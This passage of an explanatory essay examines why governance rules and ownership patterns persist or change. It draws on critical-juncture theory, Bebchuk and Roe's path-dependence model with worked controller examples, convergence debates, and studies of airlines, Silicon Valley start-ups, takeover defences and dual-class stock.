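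Capoccia accepts that earlier conditions limit the options but gives three reasons why they may not determine the outcome. First, favourable conditions can last a long time without producing change if no politician mobilises the people who want it. The historical sociologist Thomas Ertman found that Britons had demanded parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, more loudly in hard times, but the Reform Act came only in 1832, after a series of choices by a few politicians, including Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Second, an attempt at change may narrowly fail even when conditions favour it (a "near miss"). Third, the result may be something that nobody wanted. Stathis Kalyvas showed that both the Catholic Church and conservative politicians opposed the creation of religious parties in nineteenth-century Europe, but their tactical responses to anticlerical liberals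 created such parties.

Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which lead to a particular result while the constraints are loose. If the drone company runs short of cash and has to reopen its charter, the shortage is a permissive condition. An investor's offer to provide money if the company abolishes the panel is a productive condition. The shortage alone might pass without any change to the charter, and the company would probably refuse the same offer in a good year. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes a similar distinction within a single event, between what the event allows to happen and what it brings about.

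This helps with corporate crises, because people tend to credit the crisis with whatever followed it. A crisis explains why the rules were open to change that month, but something else, such as the terms of a rescue or who the new directors were, usually explains which rules were adopted.

Collier and Munck would drop contingency from the definition. They prefer the older view of a critical juncture as a large, rapid and discontinuous change with lasting effects, and they leave research on each case to establish how much choice people had. Researchers can then use the term without first proving that people had a free choice. But this definition excludes near misses, because an attempt that fails produces no large change. That is a serious loss for a study of whether governance rules last, since failed attempts that came close to changing a rule are some of the best evidence of what protects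 it. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition suits such a study better, provided that researchers look for earlier conditions as carefully as they look for choices.

### When nothing settles

A period of open choice may also lead to another one. Bernhard (2015), in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, examines Germany from the fall of the Empire in 1918 to the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949, a period when one regime after another failed to last. Bernhard gives three causes: shocks from outside, changes in who the main actors are, and a mismatch between how a regime came about and what would sustain it. A company has the third problem if it adopts a rule to attract its first donors and then needs investors to keep that rule in place.

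The Nazi takeover in January 1933 is a model critical juncture when measured against the twelve years of the regime, but only one upheaval in a series when measured against Bernhard's whole period, 1918 to 1949. Both descriptions can be right because they cover different stretches of time. A company's restructuring can also be read either way, and until some years have passed it may be impossible to know whether it founded a lasting arrangement or was merely the latest in a series.

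Instability can reinforce itself. Capoccia's chapter describes research by Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo on countries where governments often overturn formal rules or fail to enforce them. People there expect new rules to disappear too, so they don't invest in skills or organisations that depend on them, and the rules stay easy to overturn. This is the reverse of the learning and coordination effects in the drone panel example. If a company has rewritten its charter twice, lenders and job applicants have less reason to rely on the third version.

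### Change without a juncture

Other scholars deny that institutions mostly alternate between brief upheavals and long periods of stability. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, and later Mahoney and Thelen, argued that people are always trying to make institutions serve their own interests, and that small changes can add up to a transformation. They and others describe several ways this happens, all of which could occur at the drone company.

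In layering, people add new rules beside the old ones. The company might set up its own quick review for small drones, which gradually takes on most of the work. In drift, a rule stays the same but loses its effect as circumstances change. Jacob Hacker popularised this idea with a study of American social policy, in which programmes stayed in place but did not adapt as people's economic risks changed. The drone panel drifted when software updates replaced new models. In conversion, people use an old rule for a new purpose. The company's lawyers might begin to use the panel mainly to produce evidence for the company's defence in lawsuits. In displacement, a new rule replaces the old one, sometimes slowly. The board might create a rival committee, send it more cases each year, and finally remove the panel from the charter.

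Capoccia concedes that if most change happens like this, there is little reason to study in detail how an institution began. Someone looking for critical junctures at the drone company would find no dramatic vote and might conclude that the panel had lasted, even though it had stopped protecting anyone.

The two accounts can still fit together. Collier and Munck treat critical junctures as one kind of change among several and suggest studying how the kinds combine. For example, a contingent decision gave the European court a supply of cases, and the court then spent decades extending its authority one ruling at a time. Small changes after a juncture can strengthen the original choice or weaken it. An AI company's charter amendments could do either, and telling which requires checking whether each one makes it easier or harder for the original body to use its power.

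### A test for governance events

Three questions can be put to any founding, crisis or restructuring:

1. Was there a real choice? Someone with the power to decide must have had another workable option and come reasonably close to taking it.
2. Did the options narrow afterwards? An alternative that was within reach during the event must have become harder to adopt later.
3. What kept them narrow? There must be an identifiable mechanism, such as a veto, a contract that depends on the rule, or staff who joined because of it.

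A large upheaval can present real alternatives and still not be a critical juncture, because its effects don't last. The sociologist Sidney Tarrow, in a chapter that Collier and Munck summarise, compared the protests of around 1968 in three countries. They were most explosive in France, but a conservative reaction there undid most of the changes, and the protests had more lasting effects in Italy and the United States. A widely reported boardroom crisis may likewise leave a company's directors with the same options they had before. An event also isn't a critical juncture if there was no alternative to it, even if its consequences last for decades.

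The question about mechanisms is the hardest to answer, because a rule may last only because its original cause is still present. Collier and Collier, in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, separate the mechanisms that produce a legacy from those that reproduce it, and treat such "constant causes" as a rival explanation. They also expect every legacy to end eventually, so a rule can pass the test without lasting for ever. If the drone company's founder wanted the panel, still wants it and still controls most of the votes, the panel's survival for ten years is evidence of the founder's preferences. Its survival is evidence that it can last without the founder's support only if it continues after the founder has sold the shares or changed their mind.

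## Why do countries keep different patterns of company ownership?

A researcher could test whether the past matters in its own right, and not just because the people who made a choice are still in charge, by comparing places that are alike today and differ only in their past. Rich countries come fairly close to this. In the half-century after the Second World War, living standards and business practices in Western Europe, the United States and Japan grew more alike, but their large companies still had different kinds of owners.

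In the United States and Britain, large listed companies usually had dispersed ownership, with many shareholders and none in control. In other rich countries, they usually had a controlling shareholder, often a family. Julian Franks and Colin Mayer examined 171 German firms in the 1990s and found that a single owner held at least a quarter of the votes in 85% of them. Coffee (2010), in *Dispersed Ownership*, calls this division between countries the most noticeable fact about corporate governance worldwide.

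In *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (1999), the American law professors Bebchuk and Roe imagine two countries with the same laws and economic conditions today. In the past, companies usually had a controlling shareholder in country A but not in country B. Bebchuk and Roe argue that companies in the two countries would still choose different ownership now, because existing ownership directly shapes later ownership. They call this structure-driven path dependence. Existing ownership also shapes the law, which then shapes later ownership, and they call this rule-driven path dependence.

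### When keeping the old pattern is efficient

A company may be worth more if it keeps the kind of ownership it has. This part of the structure-driven argument doesn't depend on anyone being selfish or mistaken.

One reason is what Bebchuk and Roe call sunk adaptive costs. A firm may sensibly keep running an old factory that nobody would build today, because the money spent on it is gone and the factory still works. Likewise, a company with dispersed shareholders may already have spent years designing bonus schemes, recruiting independent directors and arranging its debts so that managers don't neglect the owners. German companies had to adapt to codetermination, a legal system that gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest firms. Bebchuk and Roe think that managers and large shareholders responded by settling important business in informal meetings instead of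 the boardroom, which works when a few people own big blocks of shares but wouldn't help thousands of small shareholders.

Bankers, lawyers and accountants also adapt to a country's ownership pattern. Dispersed ownership works better where there is an active takeover market and companies publish clear accounts. This is an example of complementarity, in which one institution works better when another is present. Both require years of investment by these professionals. Country B has a takeover market and clear accounts because its companies needed them, but a company in country A that dispersed its shares would have to do without them.

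Network externalities are the advantages, described earlier, of having the same arrangement as other companies. Bebchuk and Roe also suggest, more speculatively, that people value control more once they have it (an endowment effect). A family that would have paid $50 million for control of a company might demand $80 million to give it up. Finally, two kinds of ownership may have different faults but be about equally good overall (multiple optima). Then even a small difficulty in switching is a reason to keep the existing one.

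Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Multiple optima can preserve a difference only while the two options remain nearly equally good, and sunk costs matter less as a company grows. Complementarities and network externalities can grow as more companies adopt the same form, so they fit the narrow sense of path dependence best. But they better explain why German companies resembled one another than why an unusual company would stay unusual.

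### The controller who refuses

An ownership structure can also persist when everyone knows that changing it would make the company more valuable. Bebchuk and Roe show this with a company of 100 shares. Its founder sold 50 to the public and kept 50, which give her control.

Conditions have changed since then. With her in control, the company is worth $100. Her half is worth $60 and the public's half $40, because she enjoys private benefits of control, gains she does not share with the other owners. For example, she might sell supplies to the company at a high price or enjoy being in charge. If she sold her block to many small investors, these benefits would end and the company would be worth $110, or $1.10 a share.

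| | Controller's half | Public's half | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| Dispersed | $55 | $55 | $110 |
| Change | −$5 | +$15 | +$10 |

She would lose $5, so she refuses. The other shareholders would receive the whole $10 gain plus the $5 she loses, and she cannot now charge them more for the shares she sold them years ago. Selling all the company's assets to an entrepreneur for $110 would not help her either, since half the proceeds would go to the public.

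If she had waited until now to sell any shares, she would have sold all 100 to dispersed investors, because that would have brought her $110, compared with $100 from keeping a controlling block. So the same company, under the same laws, ends up with either dispersed owners or a controlling shareholder depending on when it went public.

The other shareholders would gain three times what she would lose, so paying her between $5 and $15 to agree would leave both sides better off. But each shareholder has a reason to leave the payment to the others. Someone with one share gains 30 cents if the plan succeeds, whether or not he contributes, and his contribution hardly affects whether it succeeds.

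She could instead try to buy the public's shares first. At 80 cents each they would cost her $40, and she could then sell the whole company for $110 and have $70 left, $10 more than she has now. She gains at any total price below $50. But a shareholder who expects the plan to go through knows that his share will soon be worth $1.10, so he will not sell it for 80 cents. If everyone holds out for $1.10, she has to pay $55 and is left with $55, the same as she would have had from selling her block.

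Both failures depend on the other owners being numerous and unorganised. The controller's refusal, like a charter rule, is therefore harder to overcome after a company lists its shares.

Managers of companies without a controlling shareholder can block changes too. Suppose such a company is worth $100 to its shareholders, its managers enjoy $3 of private benefits, and a buyer who wants control offers $110. The managers would gain their share of the extra $10 but lose the $3, so they will oppose the sale if they own less than 30% of the stock. They can refuse to propose a merger and can fight a hostile bid. But their position is weaker than a controlling shareholder's, because a determined bidder can appeal directly to the other shareholders, while nobody can buy a controlling block from an owner who won't sell.

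### How large a gain can one owner block?

The controller in the example would accept dispersed ownership if it made the company worth more than $120. At $122, for instance, her half would be worth $61, a dollar more than she has now. Bebchuk and Roe therefore claim that a wide range of improvements will fail, but not that every improvement will.

The limit follows from comparing what she receives in each case. Let k be her fraction of the shares, V the company's total value under her control, including her private benefits, B the value of those benefits, and W the company's value under dispersed ownership. While in control she receives B, plus her fraction of the rest:

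B + k(V − B)

After dispersal she would receive kW. She refuses as long as kW is smaller, and dividing both sides by k gives the condition:

W < V + B(1 − k)/k

In the example, B must be $20, since $20 plus half of the remaining $80 gives her $60. The limit is then $100 + $20 × 0.5/0.5 = $120.

A footnote in Bebchuk and Roe's working paper of November 1999 prints the fraction upside down, as k/(1 − k). The two versions agree only when k is one half, as it is in their example. A case with a smaller stake shows that the formula derived above is right. In Open Casebook's *Sales of Control*, a controller owns 10% of a company's shares but has enough votes to run it. The company is worth $125, including $25 of private benefits, so she receives $25 plus a tenth of the other $100, or $35. If a buyer has to offer every shareholder the same price, she will accept only if the whole company fetches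 more than $350, which makes her tenth worth more than $35. The formula above also gives $350 (125 + 25 × 9), while the printed version gives about $128, of which she would receive less than $13.

The size of the controller's stake matters a great deal. In the next table, the company's value under her control stays at $100 and her private benefits stay at $20, while her stake changes.

| Controller's share of the stock | What she receives while in control | Company value above which she gives way |
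|---|---|---|
| 75% | $80 | about $107 |
| 50% | $60 | $120 |
| 25% | $40 | $160 |
| 10% | $28 | $280 |

With 10% of the stock, she would turn down a plan to double the company's value, because she keeps all of her private benefits but would receive only a tenth of the gain. To control a company with so small a stake, she needs a device such as shares with extra votes.

The table also shows how a veto can grow stronger without anyone intending it. Each time a founder sells stock to raise money but keeps the votes, she moves down the table, and it takes a larger gain to make her give up control. This is path dependence in the narrow sense, and it will matter for the founders of AI companies.

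Private benefits, unlike legal fees, may also grow in proportion to a company's value. If they are always a fifth of that value, a controller with half the stock can block any improvement of up to 20%, whether the company is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. If they are instead a pleasure worth a fixed $20 million to her, she can block improvements of up to 2% at the smaller size but only 0.02% at the larger one. The strength of this mechanism therefore depends on what she gets from control, which outsiders can rarely measure.

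The law could remove the obstacle by abolishing private benefits. The controller's half would then be worth $50 while she was in control, and she would welcome any increase in the company's value. Bebchuk and Roe doubt that any country has achieved this.

The law also affects sales of control from one controlling shareholder to another. Bebchuk's *Efficient and Inefficient Sales of Corporate Control* (1994) compares the American rule, which lets a buyer pay the controller more per share than other shareholders, with the rule in some other countries, which requires an equal offer to all shareholders. The American rule blocks fewer efficient sales, but also fewer inefficient ones. Paying a premium for control helps new controllers replace old ones, so it can improve the management of companies while leaving ownership concentrated.

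The link between private benefits and concentrated ownership is less certain than the arithmetic in the example of the 100 shares. Bebchuk had argued elsewhere that where control is very rewarding, founders will keep it from the start, since otherwise someone else will seize it. Scholars have made a similar argument about sports teams, whose owners enjoy winning. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (2024) challenges such accounts with the history of American media. Many big publishers, broadcasters and film studios had no controlling shareholder in the decades after the Second World War, and it became normal for very rich owners to dominate media companies only in the 1980s. Yet owning a studio was presumably as glamorous in 1960 as in 1990. This history does not affect the 100-share example, which begins with a controller already in place, but it suggests that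 private benefits alone are a poor guide to which companies will have one.

### How owners shape the law

American share ownership became dispersed partly because the law kept financial institutions from owning large blocks. At the end of the nineteenth century, banks could neither operate across state lines nor hold big stakes in companies. Life insurers could operate nationally and began to buy such stakes, but by 1906 new laws had stopped them too.

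In Bebchuk and Roe's rule-driven argument, such laws can reinforce themselves. Where shareholders are dispersed, professional managers run the big companies and can spend company money on lobbying. They want laws that make hostile takeovers difficult and keep banks and funds from buying large blocks of shares, and American managers have lobbied for both. These laws preserve dispersed ownership, and with it the managers' influence when legislators next consider the subject.

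In countries where controlling shareholders are common, they are the richest lobby. They have little use for a law against hostile takeovers, because they can defeat a takeover by refusing to sell. They care more about rules that let them keep their private benefits of control. If those rules survive, control stays valuable, so owners hold on to it and keep lobbying the next generation of legislators. In Germany, union leaders have a similar interest in codetermination. Both are cases of increasing returns to power, in which a group uses its power to preserve the rules that sustain it.

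Even legislators who ignored every lobbyist might keep the old rules, because lawyers, accountants and managers have trained under them and new rules would make some of that training useless. A country could have one set of rules for controlled companies and another for dispersed ones, but companies would try to choose the more convenient set. American bankruptcy law had separate chapters for public and private companies from 1938 to 1978. Public companies kept finding ways to file under the chapter for private ones, and Congress eventually ended the division.

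Companies can escape national rules by contract or by moving, but only within limits. A company can copy another country's protections for small shareholders into its charter, but it can't copy the judges and precedents that make those protections work. In the 1970s and 1980s some German companies tried to get round codetermination by giving work to subcommittees with fewer employee members, and the courts stopped them. An American company can switch to Delaware's corporate law with no other consequences, whereas a company that moves between countries usually faces new taxes and regulations as well.

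The rule-driven channel probably strengthens national patterns more than it strengthens any one company's founding rules. An American manager who lobbies against takeovers has thousands of allies, but a company with a unique rule must lobby alone, and legislators have little reason to write a law for it.

### Would competition make countries alike?

Hansmann and Kraakman did not expect the differences to last. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), they argued that business and legal elites in the leading economies had come to agree on what they call the standard model. In this model, shareholders have ultimate control, managers serve their interests, and the law protects small shareholders from large ones. Workers and customers are protected by contracts and regulation rather than by board seats. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that the rival models, which gave power to managers,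 employees or the state, had been tried and had lost their appeal. They expected company practice to follow the consensus before the law did.

Hansmann and Kraakman reply to Bebchuk and Roe that a controller need not share the gains from a change. In many countries the law might let her force the other shareholders to sell at the existing low price, for example through a merger they cannot refuse. In the example, she would pay them $40, sell the whole company for $110 and keep $70, so she would no longer have a reason to oppose the change. Hansmann and Kraakman think the law is especially likely to allow this where controllers already take large private benefits, since a legal system that tolerates those benefits will probably also tolerate forced sales at a low price.

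The reply works only if the new buyers will pay $1.10 a share. They might fear being forced out at a low price themselves, since the country's courts had just let a controller do this to small shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman recognise that the company must be able to bind itself to treating small shareholders better. They suggest that it could list its shares on a foreign exchange with stricter rules, as some Israeli companies had done on NASDAQ, or write protections into its charter. The disagreement is therefore about whether a company in a weak legal system can credibly commit to stricter rules.

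Some controlling owners want things that money can't replace. A family may want to run the largest business in its region or give jobs to incompetent relatives, and Hansmann and Kraakman suspect that this is common in Europe. They concede that such companies can survive competition and even expand, because an owner who cares mainly about size will reinvest at any return above zero, while rivals have to pay their shareholders a market return. But they expect these families to become poorer relative to other investors, and new companies to raise money elsewhere. Their example was the Neuer Markt, a section of the Frankfurt exchange with stricter disclosure for young companies, which closed in 2003. Their forecast for countries therefore allows individual old companies to keep the same ownership for a long time while the economy changes around them.

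Bebchuk and Roe anticipated the argument from competition. The figures of $100 and $110 in their example already include any business the company loses because of its inferior ownership. A company worth $100 when it could be worth $110 is not bankrupt, and it may have a better product than its rivals or face few of them. Many established companies finance themselves from their own profits, so investors cannot refuse them money. Those that sell new shares may only have to sell a few more to raise the same amount. This defence is convincing for a mature manufacturer but least convincing for a company that must raise large amounts of new capital every year.

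The law professor Ronald Gilson, in *Globalizing corporate governance* (2004), asks whether governance converges in form or in function. Two countries may solve the same problem with different institutions, and because formal structures are hard to change, Gilson expected their results to become alike sooner than their laws. Research from 1994 gives some support to the idea that different institutions can produce similar results. Steven Kaplan found that similar factors led to turnover among top executives in Germany, Japan and the United States. Kaplan and Bernadette Minton also concluded that appointing outsiders to company boards in Japan served much the same purpose as takeovers and proxy fights in the United States.

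Laws can also converge while practice stays different. *Convergence of Corporate Governance* gives the example of bribery, which every country outlaws but which is far more common in some countries than in others. The drone company's safety panel shows a similar gap within one firm, since its clause stayed the same while its work disappeared. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that practice would converge so far ahead of formal rules, because they thought the rules were easier to change than Gilson believed. Kaplan's evidence is also limited, because although boards in all three countries may replace a failing chief executive in similar circumstances, no board can replace a failing controlling shareholder.

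### Why one reform at a time may fail

Schmidt and Spindler (2000), in *Path Dependence, Corporate Governance and Complementarity*, share Bebchuk and Roe's doubts about convergence but disagree about when ownership patterns stop persisting. Bebchuk and Roe think a pattern will change if the gain is large enough. Schmidt and Spindler agree when switching costs are the obstacle, but argue that path dependence has another cause, which pressure can make worse.

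They compare it to a hiker who always walks uphill. She stops at the top of the nearest hill, though there may be a higher one across the valley, because she would have to go downhill first to reach it. Where she ends up depends on where she began, even if walking takes no effort.

When the parts of a governance system complement each other, changing one part at a time can make the system worse before it gets better. Schmidt and Spindler describe two combinations that work. In the Anglo-American one, ownership is dispersed, the public is well informed, and a manager who performs badly may lose the company to a takeover. In the German one, hostile takeovers are rare, and banks, large shareholders and employees watch the managers from a separate supervisory board, where they learn things that the public does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the German combination is worth 100 and the American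 one 110, but that German boards combined with American takeover rules are worth only 90. A country that has the German combination and changes its takeover law first would fall from 100 to 90, and the quickest way to recover the loss would be to repeal the new law.

Strong competition does not help in this case, because a company or country in trouble is least able to withstand the descent. Extreme pressure might destroy everyone who is not on the highest hill, and the survivors would then look alike. Schmidt and Spindler distinguish this from convergence, because no company would have changed. They also think countries could converge on the worse of two systems if the better one worked only in isolation.

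They also apply the argument to individual companies, since a company that adopts another country's form of governance takes legal and commercial risks that other companies in its own country avoid.

The theory's weakness is that nobody knows in advance which elements of a system depend on each other. Germany's belated ban on insider trading conflicted with a system that relied on well-informed insiders, but Schmidt and Spindler think the ban may still have been an improvement, and they admit that they do not know how to weigh the two effects. Unless these dependencies can be identified beforehand, any reform's success or failure can be explained afterwards by whether it fitted the system. Schmidt and Spindler make the same criticism of switching costs, a concept they consider loose enough to explain almost anything.

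Complementarity may also speed up change once it begins. If takeover rules, boards and bank ownership support one another, the loss of one makes the others less useful. Gordon (2017), in *Convergence and Persistence in Corporate Law and Governance*, gives the example of banks that monitor companies because they have lent them money for decades. If global competition pushes the banks into short-term deals, the benefits of their monitoring may disappear, and companies would then have less reason to keep bankers on their boards.

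### Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States since the 1990s

Germany and Japan were the main test cases, and observers in the late 1990s drew opposite conclusions from them. Bebchuk and Roe saw ownership patterns persisting in both countries. German banks had talked for years about selling their shares in industrial companies, but the number of stakes of 5% or more that financial institutions held in the hundred largest firms rose from about forty in 1990 to more than fifty in 1996. Japanese banks and insurers had kept nearly the same holdings in the largest firms for three decades, even though the banking system broke down during that time.

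Hansmann and Kraakman thought the established patterns of company ownership in Germany and Japan were beginning to break down. In December 1999 the German government proposed abolishing a tax of up to 50% on companies' gains from selling shares in other companies. In Japan, bank mergers and the search for higher returns were loosening the keiretsu, groups of companies that owned shares in one another.

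They were closer to the truth about these holdings. Gordon's survey, written almost two decades later, gives Germany and Japan as its examples of countries where cross-holdings had been unwinding. The German tax exemption took effect in 2002. If the tax had been keeping owners from selling their blocks, then part of what looked like path dependence was a constant cause, in Collier and Collier's sense. Selling was expensive in the 1990s because of a law, and the banks' position would not have grown stronger over time.

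Bebchuk and Roe were more accurate about controlling owners. Gordon concludes that substantial differences in ownership remain and that the Anglo-American company with dispersed owners is not dominant worldwide. Families still control many companies, and foundations and entrepreneurs control others. China's rise has added large state-owned groups, after governments elsewhere had spent two decades selling state-owned companies.

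The theory can explain this division. A bank that owns 8% of a carmaker as an investment has few private benefits to lose, so it will sell once the tax on selling disappears. A family that runs the carmaker may refuse to sell at almost any price. This explanation fits, but it was made after the event. In 1999 Bebchuk and Roe cited both bank and family holdings as evidence of persistence, and did not predict that only one would last.

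In Britain and the United States, companies still typically have no controlling shareholder, but individuals no longer hold most of the shares. From the 1950s, the British tax system favoured saving through institutions such as pension funds, and in both countries institutional investors came to dominate the market. Gordon describes this as a reconcentration of ownership. By Bebchuk and Roe's measure little has changed, because a fund with a few per cent of every large company controls none of them. But chief executives now face a few dozen professional investors, who can act together much more easily than a hundred thousand scattered individuals could.

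Managers could not block this change as they could a merger, because a pension fund can buy shares on the exchange without anyone's permission. The veto in Bebchuk and Roe's theory protects only against changes that require the veto holder's consent, so even an entrenched structure can lose its effect through changes that don't need that consent.

American ownership may be shifting again at newly listed companies. Jay Ritter's figures showed that unequal voting rights have become much more common among them. The national pattern of dispersed ownership did not prevent this, because founders who still owned most of their companies could choose the structure they preferred, and enough investors were willing to buy the shares.

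The laws themselves have grown more alike, mainly on paper. International bodies drove much of this change. After the East Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, the World Bank made better corporate governance a condition of its help, and dozens of countries adopted governance codes based on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, first issued in 1999. But Gordon finds that countries apply the common rules differently. Many now require independent directors, for example, but vary in how they choose and use them. Gilson had expected function to converge before form, but the reverse seems to have happened here.

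The European Union is a difficult test for all these theories. Its members trade freely and share many institutions, but more than twenty years of effort have not produced a common company law. Bebchuk and Roe expected political integration to remove differences in rules if it went far enough. Gordon attributes the lack of progress less to the merits of local law than to governments that want to hinder the growth of companies spanning the Union. His explanation is a form of rule-driven persistence in which national governments block change, instead of the managers and controlling families in Bebchuk and Roe's account.

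### Old airlines and new ones

Comparisons between countries cannot hold everything else equal, since Germany and the United States differ in far more than their past ownership. Studying one industry in one country comes closer to the thought experiment. The economists Stacey Kole and Kenneth Lehn studied American airlines after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes. According to Bebchuk and Roe's summary of that 1997 study, the managers' job became more complicated and called for different governance, with more pay tied to performance, smaller boards and more concentrated ownership.

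New airlines entered the market with this governance already in place. The established ones moved towards it slowly and had not completed the change after almost twenty years. All of them operated under the same national laws and competed for the same passengers, so rule-driven path dependence cannot explain the gap. The two groups differed in whether they had formed before or after deregulation.

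The comparison does not show why the older airlines were slow. Their managers may have protected comfortable positions, as in the example of the $3 of private benefits. Their routines may also have suited a regulated industry and been hard to unlearn. In either case, the change took a long time but its direction was clear, so this is evidence of slow adjustment, not permanent lock-in.

Bebchuk and Roe argue that a founder who still owns a whole company bears the full cost of a bad structure, and so has no reason to choose one to protect private benefits at other owners' expense. New companies should therefore change a country's pattern of ownership faster than old ones do. Two things slow this change. Founders tend to choose the form local investors and lawyers know best, and existing controllers may outbid others for promising new businesses because a larger company brings them larger private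 benefits. A young company sold to an old one comes under the old one's owners and loses its own better structure.

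## How often do founding rules last in ordinary companies?

The airlines that formed before deregulation kept some of their old governance for almost twenty years. In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe noted a similar pattern across whole industries. In American census figures from 1950, industries that took shape before the factory, such as farming and retail trade, still relied much more on unpaid family workers than industries that took shape later. Researchers now call this process imprinting. An organisation picks up features of the period when it began and then keeps them.

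Stinchcombe gave three possible reasons why organisations keep the form they were founded with, and only the first requires the form to be useful. The old form may still be the best one for the work. People with an interest in the form, or a belief in it, may defend it. Or the organisation may face so little competition that it can survive with an outdated form.

### Founders' plans in Silicon Valley

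The largest test of imprinting in young companies began in 1994, when James Baron and Michael Hannan set up the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. It led to about ten journal papers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007). The researchers kept to one region and a few industries, mainly computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology, so that all the firms hired in the same labour market. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that they found 676 young technology firms with more than ten employees, selected 250 and persuaded 109 to take part, then added others over the following years. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

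Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. The researchers then sorted the answers in three ways:

- what would keep people at the firm: affection for it, interesting work, or money
- what would keep their work on track: colleagues, professional standards, formal procedures, or the boss in person
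- what the firm looked for in recruits: skills, long-term potential, or cultural fit

Founders' models for managing staff could take 36 forms, but the firms clustered around five. In the most common, the "engineering" model, firms hired people with the right skills, gave them challenging work and let colleagues keep one another in line. In the "commitment" model, firms hired people who fitted in and hoped they would come to feel like family. *The Road Taken*, by Baron, Burton and Hannan, traced how founders' models shaped the way 100 of the firms later managed their staff.

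Changing the founder's model harmed firms. *Labor Pains* followed more than 100 firms from 1991 to 1995 and found that changing the model increased employee departures, especially among the most senior, which in turn hurt later revenue growth. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) tracked the firms until June 2001. Among 154 firms, those that changed the model were more likely to fail. Among the 42 that went public during the study, market value grew more slowly after a change. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* (Hsu, Baron and colleagues) put the risk of failure after a change at three times that of firms that kept their original model.

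Replacing a founder with an outside chief executive also slowed growth in market value, but it had no appreciable effect on the risk of failure. Changing the terms on which these firms employed staff was apparently a greater threat to their survival.

Some of this may be reverse causation. Hannan told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies often change how they manage people to cut costs. A firm running out of money is more likely both to change its model and to fail, which would make the change look more dangerous than it is. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper based on US census data, addresses a similar problem by studying founders who died prematurely, since a death is seldom a response to a company's finances. Employees became more likely to leave after losing a founder, and the effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups.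 So people's attachment to a founder does not seem to fade as a company grows, and a rule that has lasted only under its founder may also depend on that person to survive.

Hannan had earlier argued, with John Freeman, that an organisation's mission is the hardest thing about it to change, followed by its form of authority, its core technology and its marketing. That ranking suggests that a rule protecting a mission is more likely to last. But Hannan and colleagues also observe that companies regularly change their legal ownership and financial structure without changing their identity. Their findings on employment models therefore apply to a charter rule only if employees regard it as part of what they joined. Abolishing the drone company's safety panel could be as disruptive as a new employment model if half the engineers came because of it, but might matter little to them if they have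 barely heard of it.

### Charter terms after a company lists its shares

Most companies copy terms that other companies already use instead of writing unusual rules. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997), by Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner, explains this by applying the benefits of learning and coordination described earlier to single clauses. Courts have already interpreted a standard term, and future lawsuits by other companies that use it may clarify it further. A standard term can therefore outlast a better alternative. In an earlier article, Kahan and Klausner wrote that lawyers may also copy other lawyers or keep a familiar term out of habit.

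These benefits do little for a one-off clause like the drone panel, but they help explain why takeover defences last. These defences are provisions that make it harder to buy control of a company without its board's consent. In *The Bonding Hypothesis of Takeover Defenses* (2015), William Johnson, Jonathan Karpoff and Sangho Yi found that newly listed American companies used more defences if they had large customers, dependent suppliers or close business partners. Such partners may invest in the relationship only if they expect the company to keep its promises, and a new owner might not.

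Their later paper, *The Lifecycle Effects of Firm Takeover Defenses* (2022), found that defences were associated with higher market values among young firms but lower values as firms aged. Even so, companies rarely removed them, and did so only when the defences had become very costly and were fairly easy to remove. This fits poorly with Liebowitz and Margolis's expectation that owners would get rid of arrangements that cost them money. It fits Bebchuk and Roe's account better, because charter amendments have to start with the board, and a takeover threatens the directors' own jobs.

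Staggered boards, a defence against takeovers, quickly became rare among the largest companies. Directors on these boards are divided into three groups, and shareholders elect only one group each year, so a hostile buyer has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. About three in five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had staggered boards at the start of this century, but only about one in ten did two decades later. A clinic at Harvard Law School that Bebchuk directed sped up the decline by submitting proposals to end staggered boards on behalf of pension funds and other institutions. Around 100 large companies gave up their staggered boards between 2012 and 2014.

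Those proposals were not binding, and under Delaware law a board could have declined to amend the charter. But directors who ignored a majority of their shareholders risked losing their seats at the next election. Standard wording also helped the campaign, because investors could send much the same proposal to every company. Smaller firms attracted less of this attention, and newly listed companies kept adopting staggered boards.

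Founders with extra votes are in a much stronger position than these directors. At Meta, outside shareholders have repeatedly cast most of their votes for equal voting rights, but Mark Zuckerberg has used his shares to defeat the proposal each time. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that companies with unequal voting rights tended to be worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that this premium later became, on average, a discount. Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founders have even more reason to keep control as they sell down their stakes, as the earlier table of controllers' stakes also showed.

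Unequal voting rights usually end for reasons that have little to do with pressure from other shareholders. The charter may set an expiry date or convert the high-vote shares when the founder sells them or dies, or another company may buy the business. Occasionally the other shareholders pay to end the arrangement. When Hubbell, a maker of electrical equipment, merged its two classes of shares in 2015, holders of the high-vote shares received an extra $28 a share, about $200 million in all. Bebchuk and Roe thought scattered shareholders would struggle to organise such a payment. It was possible at Hubbell because the company itself made the offer.

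A few families have used special shares to protect a mission. The Ochs-Sulzberger family elects about 70% of the directors of the New York Times Company through a separate class of stock. The arrangement dates from the 1960s, and the family defends it as a guarantee of editorial independence. Unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who also had a mission to protect, the family owns shares that pay dividends and has its reputation tied to the newspaper.

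### Ben & Jerry's

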